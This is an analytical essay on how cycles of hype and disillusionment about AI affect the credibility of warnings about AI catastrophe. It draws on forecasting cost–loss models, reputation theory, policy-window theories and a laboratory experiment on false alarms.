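# Boom and disillusionment cycles and the credibility of AI risk warnings

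## Cycles of belief about AI and the question they raise

Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through several cycles of high expectations and disappointment since researchers named the field in the 1950s. In a boom, many people come to believe that AI is advancing fast and will soon do much more. In a disillusionment, many conclude, rightly or wrongly, that AI has stalled or that its promoters oversold it. The recent booms have also brought warnings, some about fraud, bias or lost jobs. The gravest warnings are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Those who give them fear that humans might fail to control such systems and, at worst, go extinct.

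Warnings of that kind depend on the same belief that drives the booms, that AI will get much better. If it will not, there is less to fear from it. Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, wrote in a 2024 commentary for VentureBeat that if progress levels out, worries about threats to humanity's existence "could be moot". The question is how swings in this belief affect the warnings and the standing of the people who give them.

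### The hype cycle and its critics

The popular picture of boom and disillusionment is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that the technology research firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and sells to companies deciding when to invest. Gartner divides the curve into five phases. In the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough draws press attention, often before anyone has a usable product. Success stories then raise expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", even as many products fail. In the "trough of disillusionment", trials fail to deliver, interest wanes and some producers go out of business. Survivors keep their investors only if they improve their products enough to satisfy early customers. Second- and third-generation products appear on the "slope of enlightenment", and mainstream adoption takes off on the "plateau of productivity".

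Gartner has moved generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code, along this curve on schedule. In a June 2024 report, it placed the technology past the peak and said that most of the investment had yet to produce the business value companies expected, as 404 Media reported. By August 2025, Gartner had placed generative AI in the trough (BigDATAwire, 2025). But Gartner's analysts decide where each technology goes, so a good fit between their placements and the curve is weak evidence for the curve.

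Outsiders who looked for Gartner's hype cycle have mostly failed to find it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases and found incongruities in the firm's reports. They suggested a looser version of the idea, in which analysts look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary models of a technology's life. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's charts. A blog note, *Worth Reading* (2020), lists some of his conclusions: observers missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream, many technologies died out, and others progressed unnoticed.

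In 2024 The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's exercise. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others came into wide use without going through that cycle. The one-fifth figure is uncertain because it rests on analysts' impressions of other people's moods, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania called the data "vibe-based".

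So nobody can use the curve to predict whether AI will recover from a trough or crash after a peak. The criticism doesn't refute the simpler observation that expectations sometimes overshoot and fall back, which is all that "boom" and "disillusionment" mean here.

### A short chronology

Newspapers were reporting extravagant hopes for AI by 1958, when the New York Times wrote that the US Navy expected a new electronic computer to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) compare that passage with equally breathless coverage from about sixty years later. They hold that such hype brought on the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding and interest fell after AI had disappointed expectations.

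A milder dip came in 2020. In *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, Cross wrote in The Economist that many people felt AI had failed to deliver. They had heard enormous forecasts, such as the accounting firm PwC's prediction that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Within weeks of the article, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT was developed.

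OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

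By the summer of 2024, enthusiasm for generative AI had cooled. On 6 August, Goldman (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that this fall would be painful but not a bad thing. Early-stage investment deals in generative AI had dropped 76% from their peak in the third quarter of 2023, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thought a new AI winter might be starting. Five weeks after Goldman's article, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

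Belief rose again in early 2025. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that the expectation of transformative AGI within a few years "swept the AI world" in this period. Sentiment swung back in the second half of the year. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August, disappointed many people who had expected a leap. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews, conducted for MIT Technology Review's "Hype Correction" package of stories, with prominent researchers who were as worried as before.

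New advances and new warnings followed in 2026. Early in the year, a columnist at UnHerd who regards fears of AI catastrophe as an expensive fiction complained that "doom is back". In October, Gartner (2026) reported that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications built on them are reliable and earn back their cost.

### Belief and capability

That chronology mostly records what people thought about AI rather than what AI systems could do, and the two can move in opposite directions.

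In the second half of 2025, for example, Wiblin reports that forecasts of when AI would shake up the world moved later than they had been before reasoning models existed, even though the models of late 2025 were far more capable than those of mid-2024. The forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent, because a forecast concerns the pace ahead, and somebody can be impressed by a new model while expecting fewer like it. The reasons BigDATAwire gives for the trough of August 2025 have even less to do with the models. A company with poorly organised data can become disillusioned with AI even while the technology is improving, and only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI. Fewer than half had formal policies on how staff use it.

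Early expectations for self-driving cars far exceeded what the cars could do. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recounts that Elon Musk of Tesla described self-driving as almost a solved problem in 2015, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". By 2022 a backlash had set in, and a widely read article declared that self-driving cars were going nowhere. The technology took longer than the enthusiasts had predicted, but it was still advancing, and by 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities.

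Thais defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. Hype in this sense is a fault in what someone claims, whereas a boom is a state of widespread belief, which can be well founded. The distinction matters for judging warnings because a drop in concern about AI during a disillusionment is a change in what people believe, and the danger may have grown in the meantime.

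### What counts as a false alarm

Research on warnings, most of it about storms, floods and other hazards, uses terms that can also be applied to AI, though they fit imperfectly. The term "policy window" comes from political science.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A warning after which the event it warned of does not happen | A tsunami siren sounds and no wave arrives |
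| False alarm ratio | The share of warnings issued that turn out to be false alarms | An office issues ten flood warnings and three floods follow: the ratio is 70% |
| Cry-wolf effect | A fall in trust in warnings, or in response to them, that earlier false alarms have caused | After evacuating for two hurricanes that turned away, a family stays home for the third |
| Policy window | A short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass | Birth defects from the drug thalidomide helped to push a stalled drug-safety bill through the US Congress in 1962 |
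| Scorable warning | A warning specific enough in date and content for people to judge it right or wrong later | "An AI system will black out a city of a million people before 2028" |

A false alarm need not be a mistake. Grossman put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 5%. If someone warns of twenty separate events that each really have a 5% chance of happening, on average nineteen of the warnings will be false alarms, even though the forecaster made no error. Whether the warnings were sensible depends on how bad the events would be and how burdensome the precautions are. With a single catastrophe, the outcome would provide very little evidence of whether 5% was a better estimate than 1% or the 70% that one AI researcher had given.

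Many of the best-known AI warnings cannot become false alarms in the strict sense, at least not soon, because they made no definite prediction with a deadline. Neither of the 2023 statements gave a date by which disaster would strike. The pause letter asked for a precautionary policy, which is different from predicting what will happen without one. Grossman's commentary reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believed AGI "could" arrive within five years. If it does not, Hinton can fairly reply that he only called it possible.

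People may count AI risk warnings as false alarms even if a strict tally would not. New models keep coming out, daily life goes on, and someone who remembers the word "extinction" from 2023 may feel that the warnings have had enough time to come true. This impression could affect the credibility of later warnings as much as any strict tally. It also makes the effect of false alarms harder to study for AI than for hurricanes, whose failure to arrive is a public fact with a date.

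### Two hypotheses and three audiences

The first hypothesis is that people who have seen an AI warning apparently fail will trust the next one less, or do less about it, than they otherwise would. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears that people who announced AGI too early may have set up "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" for the day it does arrive.

A cry-wolf effect would show up after a disillusionment, when belief in AI's progress recovers. If concern and trust then stayed below their earlier levels, that would point to the effect, provided nothing else had damaged the warners' reputation in the meantime. A dip in concern during the disillusionment would not be enough to confirm it, because people who think AI has stalled have reason to worry less about it even if they trust the warners as much as before. The hypothesis fails if trust holds steady through the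 disillusionments, or if each new boom restores it completely, since people would then have revised only their view of the technology.

The second hypothesis is that surges of belief open policy windows. If so, laws on AI risk should cluster in the months after a surge, stalled proposals should start to advance, and the chance of passing them should shrink as belief declines. The hypothesis would fail if legislatures passed such laws just as often in quiet periods, or if booms produced hearings, summits and speeches but no binding rules. It would also fail if the laws passed after a boom were already on their way. That is a serious possibility for the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release.

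Both hypotheses could be true at once. Each boom would then open a window for new proposals, but the people giving warnings would have less credibility than they had during the last one. Both could also be false, for instance if concern rises steadily as people encounter AI at work and at school, whatever the mood about the latest model. The two hypotheses imply different advice. Someone who believes only the first should hold back during a boom and save strong warnings for dangers that are close and specific, while someone who believes only the second should speak up while people are listening, because the window may close before anyone is certain.

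The answer may also differ among the general public, officials and legislators, and the press and commentators. Most of the evidence in the chronology records the moods of AI researchers, investors and corporate buyers, which other groups may not have shared. In February 2025, for example, short forecasts were spreading rapidly among AI insiders when governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Brookings notes that policymakers there moved away from the focus on existential risk, after international conferences in 2023 and 2024 had concentrated on safety.

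There are reasons to expect such splits. Members of the public can worry about AI without risking anything, and few of them keep track of who predicted what. An official who acts on a warning spends money and political capital, and may look foolish if nothing happens. Commentators do remember old predictions, and some make a living by mocking them. The three groups also hear different messages. LaCroix and colleagues point out that words such as "agent", "reasoning" and "alignment" have a narrow technical sense for specialists and a much richer, more human one for everyone else, so a claim that sounds modest in a research paper can sound like science fiction in a newspaper. The audiences also influence one another, since much of what the public and legislators know about any AI warning reaches them through journalists. If the press alone lost interest, the public and officials could stop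 responding because they had heard less, without having lost any trust.

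## What theory predicts about false alarms and policy windows

Weather forecasters have long had to decide whether to warn early or hold back. Their standard way of calculating the answer uses the cost–loss ratio, which is the cost of acting on a warning divided by the loss if the event strikes and nobody has acted. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the ratio to Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises false alarms until the villagers ignore him, and then a wolf comes.

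### When a warning is worth giving

The villagers' costs depend on whether they run to help and whether there is a wolf. C is the cost of running, mostly lost work, and L is the value of the sheep a wolf would kill.

| | No wolf | Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers respond | C | C |
| Villagers do not respond | 0 | L |

Suppose an alarm costs the village C and a wolf attack without an alarm costs it L. If the boy believes there is a wolf with probability p, his silence costs the village pL on average, so he should shout whenever p exceeds C/L. Roulston and Smith put the cost of a response at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each), so the boy should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is over 10%. If all his alarms came at chances barely above 10%, about 90% of them would be false, and the village would still do better by answering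 every one. Roulston and Smith reckon that the villagers in the fable found even a false alarm ratio of about 67% too high.

The standard calculation assumes that people always respond to a warning. Roulston and Smith instead add a compliance rate, q, the probability that people act when warned. The expected cost of a warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL, where C is the cost of protective action, p is the probability of the event, and L is the loss if it hits people who haven't acted. If q were fixed, even at a low value, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning would still be C/L. The threshold changes only if frequent false alarms make people comply less.

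To see how far it moves, Roulston and Smith make two simplifying assumptions. Forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, so a boy who shouts only when he is at least 80% sure gets help 80% of the time, and one who shouts at 10% gets it 10% of the time. Writing c for C/L, the threshold that minimises the village's average cost is

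(2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3

This is about 58% for a very small c and 59% for the fable's c of 0.1. A low threshold catches more wolves, but it also lowers the response to every alarm, even when a wolf is almost certainly there.

Under these assumptions, the false alarm ratio is half of one minus the threshold. If the boy shouts at a 10% chance of a wolf, the ratio is 45%, because many of his alarms come when a wolf is much more likely than that. If he waits for a 59% chance, it is 21%. At the fable's prices, a village without warnings loses an average of $300 per occasion. With a 10% threshold, it loses $57 if the villagers always come and $276 if only a tenth of the alarms bring help. Raising the threshold to 59% reduces the $276 loss to $199, which recovers only about a third of what the village loses through impatience.

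This is the best theoretical case for saving one's credibility, and it fits some real practice. The UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. But the result depends on a compliance curve that Roulston and Smith chose for convenience, and they call the real relationship "poorly understood". The result also weakens as the danger gets rarer. A second version of the model varies how often high-probability forecasts occur and how intolerant people are of false alarms. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, frequent confident forecasts and mildly intolerant users, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. With rare events and very intolerant users, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come. Warnings of an AI catastrophe look more like the second case,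 so someone who waits until the danger is almost certain may never get to give the warning.

Roulston and Smith treat the villagers' intolerance as given. In *Socio-meteorology* (2021), Sawada, Kanai and Kotani let it develop over a thousand simulated years of floods. In their model, trust in the warning system rises by a fixed step after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. How well people prepare depends half on that trust and half on their memory of past floods, which fades in years without damage. In one run, repeated false alarms over about ten years lowered trust so far that a severe flood twelve years later did more damage than it otherwise would have, although forecasters had predicted it correctly. A fairly high threshold for issuing warnings was best even when precautions cost nothing. Trust mattered most in societies with strong flood defences, where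 floods are rare and few people remember one.

That last result seems relevant to AI, since nobody has a memory of an AI catastrophe to keep them alert. Sawada and colleagues caution, however, that data do not fully support their trust equation. In their runs where false alarms hurt trust much more than missed floods did, forecasters needed a relatively high threshold, and the best threshold changed when missed floods hurt trust more.

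### One catastrophe instead of many wolves

Most of these models' assumptions fit poorly when the risk is a single unprecedented catastrophe. Both models concern losses averaged over many occasions. A village can survive losing a few sheep, so it can accept that some wolves will get through if the villagers then respond better to the next alarm. But if the first wolf kills everybody, the boy has no later alarm to save his credibility for. Holding back then makes sense only if he expects to get clearer evidence of the wolf before it reaches the village.

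Roulston and Smith also assume reliable forecasts, meaning that rain follows one in ten of the forecasts that give it a 10% chance. Nobody can run that check on a 10% chance of human extinction. There is also no agreed value for the loss, L. If L is enormous, C/L is close to zero, and almost any conceivable apocalypse would justify a warning and a response under the rule. The cost of precautions, C, is disputed too, since delaying a useful technology for years costs far more than an hour of six people's time. Finally, a response in the payoff table always saves all the sheep, whereas a pause or a safety law might fail.

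In the flood model, only a correct warning raises trust. Someone who warns of extinction can't gain trust this way, because no one would be left if the warning were correct. They can build a reputation only through smaller predictions, such as what the next generation of AI systems will be able to do.

### How much a quiet period should count

People who hear a warning and then see nothing happen should lower their opinion of the warner, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives the amount. The new odds between two views equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's probability under the first view to its probability under the second.

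An observer might think it equally likely that AI poses no risk of catastrophe and that it poses a 10% risk over the next ten years, at a constant yearly rate. If the risk is 10%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%, so the chance of three such years is 0.9 to the power 0.3, or 96.9%, compared with 100% if there is no risk. After three years without a catastrophe, the observer's odds that the warning was right therefore move only from 50:50 to about 49:51, and the warner loses almost no credibility.

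The same quiet period is much stronger evidence against a confident prediction with a date. If someone was 90% sure of a catastrophe within three years, they gave three quiet years only a 10% chance, so even odds that their view was right fall to about 9:91.

| What the warner said | Chance of three quiet years if the warner was right | Even odds against "no risk" become |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk over ten years, at a constant yearly rate | 96.9% | 49:51 |
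| 10% risk over ten years, all of it after the third year | 100% | 50:50 |
| 70% risk over ten years, at a constant yearly rate | 69.7% | 41:59 |
| 90% chance within three years | 10% | 9:91 |

If three quiet years lead a listener to stop believing someone who warned of a 10% risk, the listener has overreacted, unless there are other grounds for doubt. Sceptics can fairly answer that if three years of experience barely count against a claim, it did not deserve much belief on the warner's word alone. The arithmetic does not settle how credible the warner should have been at the start.

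Other evidence from those three years can matter much more than the absence of disaster. Suppose the warner had also put an 80% chance on rapid progress in AI over the period, and the sceptic 40%. If progress is rapid, even odds move to 2:1 in the warner's favour. If AI stalls, they move to 3:1 in the sceptic's favour. Disillusioned people therefore have a good reason to listen to the warner less if AI has really stalled. If they are mistaken about the stall, they should trust the warner more than they did at the start once they notice the mistake.

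### Warnings that prevent the harm

The calculation also assumes that the warning changed nothing. But when people prevent the harm by heeding a warning, the warning later looks like a false alarm. This is the prevention paradox, and it makes forecasters' records look worse the more harm their warnings prevent. Suppose there are a hundred warnings, each about a disaster that has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts. If everyone ignores them, about fifty disasters follow and the false alarm ratio is about 50%. If everyone heeds them and the precautions cut the risk by 90%, about five disasters follow and the ratio is about 95%.

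Storm warnings mostly avoid this problem because evacuating doesn't stop the storm, and people who left can see afterwards that it hit. Most proposed AI precautions are meant to prevent the event itself, so if they succeeded, people would have no visible evidence that the warnings were right.

A related problem arises when governments act on economic forecasts. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) consider a forecaster whose prediction leads to a policy that changes the outcome. If the forecaster is unsure how the policymaker will react, systematically biased forecasts can be the most accurate ones available. Repeated errors in one direction are therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is irrational when policymakers were listening.

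The paradox is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose prediction has failed, but it works only if somebody took the precautions. AI laboratories did not stop training for six months after the 2023 open letter, so its signatories cannot claim that a pause prevented the harms they warned about. Where people did act, researchers can compare them with others who did not, or look for dangerous faults that they found and repaired in time. People who issue warnings can make such checks easier by stating in advance how likely the harm is if people act and how likely it is if they do not.

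### How many alarms each warner should get

The AI researcher Katja Grace objects to the custom of allowing each person who warns of danger only a single alarm. If a wolf attack would be a hundred times worse than a wasted run up the hill, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it for one real one, which is the cost–loss rule again. She points out that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for honest alarm about something that turned out fine. She argues that people who see real dangers in AI therefore keep quiet for fear of embarrassing everyone who shares their concern. Those who answer the charge by insisting that nobody ever raised a false alarm make matters worse, because they concede that one would have been shameful.

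Grace proposes keeping detailed records of what people and movements predicted and scoring them, so that alarmists are not excused forever. That would work well for predictions about AI capabilities or misuse, where there are new outcomes every year, but badly for the central claim about extinction, which a single outcome can hardly test.

The probability at which an alarm is worth answering also differs from person to person. The ninety-nine alarms are worth answering for someone who loses a hundred times more from a wolf than from a run up the hill. A neighbour with few sheep may lose only ten times more, and is right to ignore any alarm when the chance of a wolf is below 10%. If the shepherd shouts at 2%, the shepherd and the neighbour will quarrel even though both are reasoning correctly and believe the same forecast. Similarly, a researcher who fears extinction from AI, a company that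 would have to delay a product and a minister who hopes for economic growth have very different cost–loss ratios. Their disagreement over an AI warning may look like lost trust when it is really about who bears the cost of acting, and it could have existed from the start.

Even someone who agrees with Grace about how people ought to respond has to decide what to do while people respond badly. Roulston and Smith suggest that forecasters give their honest probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the consequences. Unlike a probability, a bare "act now" makes assumptions about the listener's cost–loss ratio and patience.

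Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested a version of this idea with a computer game in which players either paid a fee or risked a larger loss. Some players saw the probability of the loss, and others saw only a recommendation based on it. Both kinds of information were equally useful for the decision. But when the fee was high and worth paying, players who saw the probability paid it 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who saw the recommendation. Bolton and Katok suggest that the damage from a false alarm depends on the gap between how certain the warning sounds and how uncertain the outcome actually is. If they are right, people who warn of a 10% chance of catastrophe should lose less credibility after a decade without one than people who say "this will kill us".

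### What listeners suspect about the warner

The players in that game had no reason to suspect the computer of an agenda, but economists who model reputation assume that an adviser may have one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when it benefits such a person to "cash in" on the reputation. A good record is therefore some reassurance, but a dishonest adviser also has reason to build one.

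Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asks how this suspicion affects honest advisers. In an AI version of the problem, a minister must decide how tightly to restrict a new system that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The adviser has evidence that is right 80% of the time, but may be either honest or biased towards restrictions whatever the evidence. Suppose they meet only once and the adviser reports danger. A minister who is certain the adviser is honest should raise the estimated chance of danger from 50% to 80%. A minister who thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased should raise it only to 60%, and one who thinks there is a 10% chance the adviser is honest should raise it to about 52%.

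An honest adviser who will advise the same minister again has a reason to lie. Biased advisers report danger more often than honest ones, so any report of danger makes the adviser look more biased. Morris proves that this holds even if the danger turns out to be real, although a correct warning does less damage to the adviser's reputation than a wrong one. An honest adviser who wants the minister to listen next year may therefore call a dangerous system safe. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the minister learns nothing from the advice.

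Two things follow for the cry-wolf hypothesis. First, trust in people who warn about AI can fall without any false alarms, because a biased person would also give warnings, whether listeners suspect a wish for regulation or for publicity. Second, when warnings become rarer during a disillusionment, some of the silence may come from people who are still worried but are protecting their reputations.

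Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, reach a similar result by another route. Their analysts are either experts, who may learn the truth at some point before an event, or quacks, who never learn anything. Experts speak only when they know, so a wrong prediction exposes a quack, and quacks must gamble. Any prediction lowers an analyst's reputation at first, while silence slowly raises it, and only a correct prediction eventually brings a large reward. Earlier predictions are more informative. This pattern holds only if the reward for being a top analyst is disproportionately large and there is a day when everyone learns who was right. Most AI warnings have no such day, so a warner can lose reputation at first and never receive the reward.

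One remedy is to make people lose something by giving a warning. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models a game between an authority and the people it may order to evacuate. The cry-wolf outcome can disappear when the authority has clearer evidence and the evacuees know it, or when the authority loses more by giving the order. By that logic, a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI should be more persuasive than one who warns while selling the product.

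### Attention and the four theories of policy change

In all these models, the listener is already paying attention. But legislatures handle only a few problems at a time, and political scientists have several theories about how problems gain and lose legislators' attention. These theories differ in how much they support the policy-window hypothesis and in what they predict after a boom.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American public opinion. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also euphoric about how quickly society can solve the problem. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. Some become discouraged, others suppress the thought or get bored, and attention shifts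 to a newer issue. In the last stage, the problem persists but receives little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

For AI, this predicts alarm and demands for quick action in a boom, followed by a decline in interest once voters and politicians see what they would have to give up to regulate it. The decline can happen without a false alarm or a stall in the technology, and a government could lose interest in AI risk while completely trusting the people who warn about it. Downs also expects the cycle mainly for problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. AI catastrophe fits only partly. The technology benefits many people and some powerful companies, but the feared harm lies in the future and would affect everyone, and each impressive new model can renew the excitement.

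Downs thought that brief public interest can have lasting effects. For example, the agency that the US government set up for its War on Poverty in the 1960s was still running after poverty had faded as a public issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Five areas is a small sample, and counts of reorganisations are weak evidence of how strict the rules were. Still, the pattern suggests that a fall in public concern need not undo the institutional changes made during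 a boom.

John Kingdon's theory puts more weight on preparation. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) describes the theory's three streams of activity, which run partly independently of one another. In the problem stream, people use events, statistics and experience with existing programmes to define a condition as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists develop and refine solutions until they are technically feasible and acceptable to enough people. The political stream consists of public opinion, interest groups and the make-up of the government. Even when a policy window opens, it takes energetic advocates, whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, to join the three streams.

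A boom in AI mainly affects the problem stream, and perhaps the public mood. On Kingdon's theory, it will produce law only where someone has a workable draft and the government is receptive. Without a draft, it will lead only to hearings and speeches. A slump closes the window but gives specialists time to improve their proposals for the next one. A bill that predates the boom is not evidence against the window hypothesis, because Kingdon expects successful bills to exist before the window opens. Evidence against the hypothesis would have to show that the bill would have passed at the same time and in the same form without the boom.

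A policy window can also open for measures other than safety laws. Schiff examined 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. They mentioned ethics often, but nearly all the events and statistics they cited as reasons to act concerned economic benefits or rivalry with other countries. A government that thinks in those terms may respond to a boom by funding research or by passing rules that speed up AI development.

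Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium covers policy change over the long run. They hold that most policy hardly changes for years because a small circle of officials, legislators and industry groups controls each subject and agrees on how to see it. Occasionally outsiders change the subject's public image or move the decision to another forum, such as the courts. More people then join in because others have, and policy changes abruptly before settling into a new stable arrangement. A boom could start such a burst, and policy would stabilize at its new level in the slump that followed. Baumgartner and Jones add that a wave of enthusiasm tends to create institutions friendly to the new industry, while a wave of criticism tends to break them up. So it matters whether people in a boom are mostly thrilled or mostly frightened. The theory is weak at predicting when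 a burst will come, and it is as compatible with years of failed warnings as with sudden success.

Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, relatively rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. Officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and found that their effect on policy depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them. The release of an impressive AI model is sudden and public but usually harms no one, so it is at best a weak focusing event. A serious accident would be a strong one, even during a period of disillusionment. On this theory, a boom alone should do little to bring about regulation, and a slump should do little to prevent it after a serious accident.

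### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The theories disagree most usefully about cases in which trust and attention come apart.

| What to observe | If there is a cry-wolf effect | If booms open policy windows |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the people who warn, once belief in AI's progress has recovered | Lower than at the same level of belief in the previous boom | No prediction, since a window depends on more than trust |
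| Warners whose dated predictions failed, compared with warners who gave only probabilities | The former lose more trust and influence | Both do equally well if their proposals are equally ready |
| Stalled bills on AI risk when belief surges | Stay stalled where legislators distrust the people behind them | Start to move, often with their main provisions intact |
| Binding laws on AI risk | Fewer in each boom than in the one before, other things being equal | Cluster in booms or soon after them, and are rare in between |
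| A serious AI accident during a disillusionment | Weaker response than the same accident would have drawn before the false alarms | Strong response only if the accident opens a window of its own |

Comparing different kinds of warners gives the most telling evidence for a cry-wolf effect. Of the possible causes of lost credibility, only the memory of failed predictions should hurt some warners more than others, since boredom, cost and a stalled technology should affect them all equally. The comparison works only when the audience remembers who said what, and some audiences don't remember.

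Both hypotheses can therefore be true at once, of different audiences. Suppose that in a first boom a bill on AI risk has a 30% chance of passing in a given year, against 4% in a quiet year, because frightened voters press their representatives to act. Disillusionment follows, and legislators who had risked their standing on the warnings feel foolish. They now trust the warners half as much, which cuts the bill's chances by half, to 15% in the next boom and 2% in a quiet year. Voters never kept track of anyone's predictions and are as frightened in the second boom as in the first, so a survey of them would show no cry-wolf effect. A count of laws would show that booms still multiply a bill's chances seven or eight times. The lost trust would show up only if someone compared how legislators responded in the two booms.

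## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and warnings

Roulston and Smith's case for holding back warnings depends on how quickly false alarms make people stop responding, and they had to guess that rate. Experimenters can measure it by randomly assigning some participants to receive more false alarms than others. Psychologists have studied the cry-wolf effect this way since at least the 1980s, when Shlomo Breznitz tested it in the laboratory. Most of the tasks involve weather, driving or machines. Experiments on AI warnings are newer and mostly about other questions.

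### The road-salting experiment

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested Roulston and Smith's remedy, which is to warn people only at higher probabilities. Their 354 participants, psychology students at the University of Washington, each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. For each night, they saw a forecast low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, a cost–loss ratio of 20%. The money was virtual, but participants with a good final balance earned a few real dollars.

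Everyone outside a control group also saw advice from a computer program. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis (LeClerc, 2014), gives a fuller account of the experiment. One group was advised to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and the thresholds for the other groups were 20%, 30% and 40%. All of them had the same 18 freezing nights. A false alarm was advice to salt before a night that stayed above freezing.

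| Chance of freezing that triggered a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score | Cost per night if a participant followed all the advice | Cost per night of participants' actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $963 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $920 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $963 | $1,012 |
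| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,138 | $1,020 |

The costs are averages based on the chance of freezing, so luck doesn't affect them. The compliance score compares participants with the control group, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what people did.

The first two rows show the cry-wolf effect. Participants who saw nine more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made costlier choices. The differences are small, and Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported that LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. Some of the lost compliance may also have been good judgement, because the extra warnings in the first row came when the chance of freezing was below 20%, and at those odds salting costs more on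 average than it saves.

Accounts of the experiment often leave out the last row, which covers the 40% threshold. Participants in that condition saw the fewest false alarms and reported the most trust, yet the advice had no net influence on their choices. They had good reason to disregard it, since 11 of the 18 freezes came without a warning, and their own choices cost them less than following the advice would have. LeClerc and Joslyn conclude that very low false alarm rates lead to worse decisions, just as very high ones do, though raising the threshold from 30% to 40% cost participants only about $7 a night. In Roulston and Smith's model, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% doubles compliance, but in the experiment compliance fell. The model probably fails to match this result because it leaves out what people learn from unwarned events.

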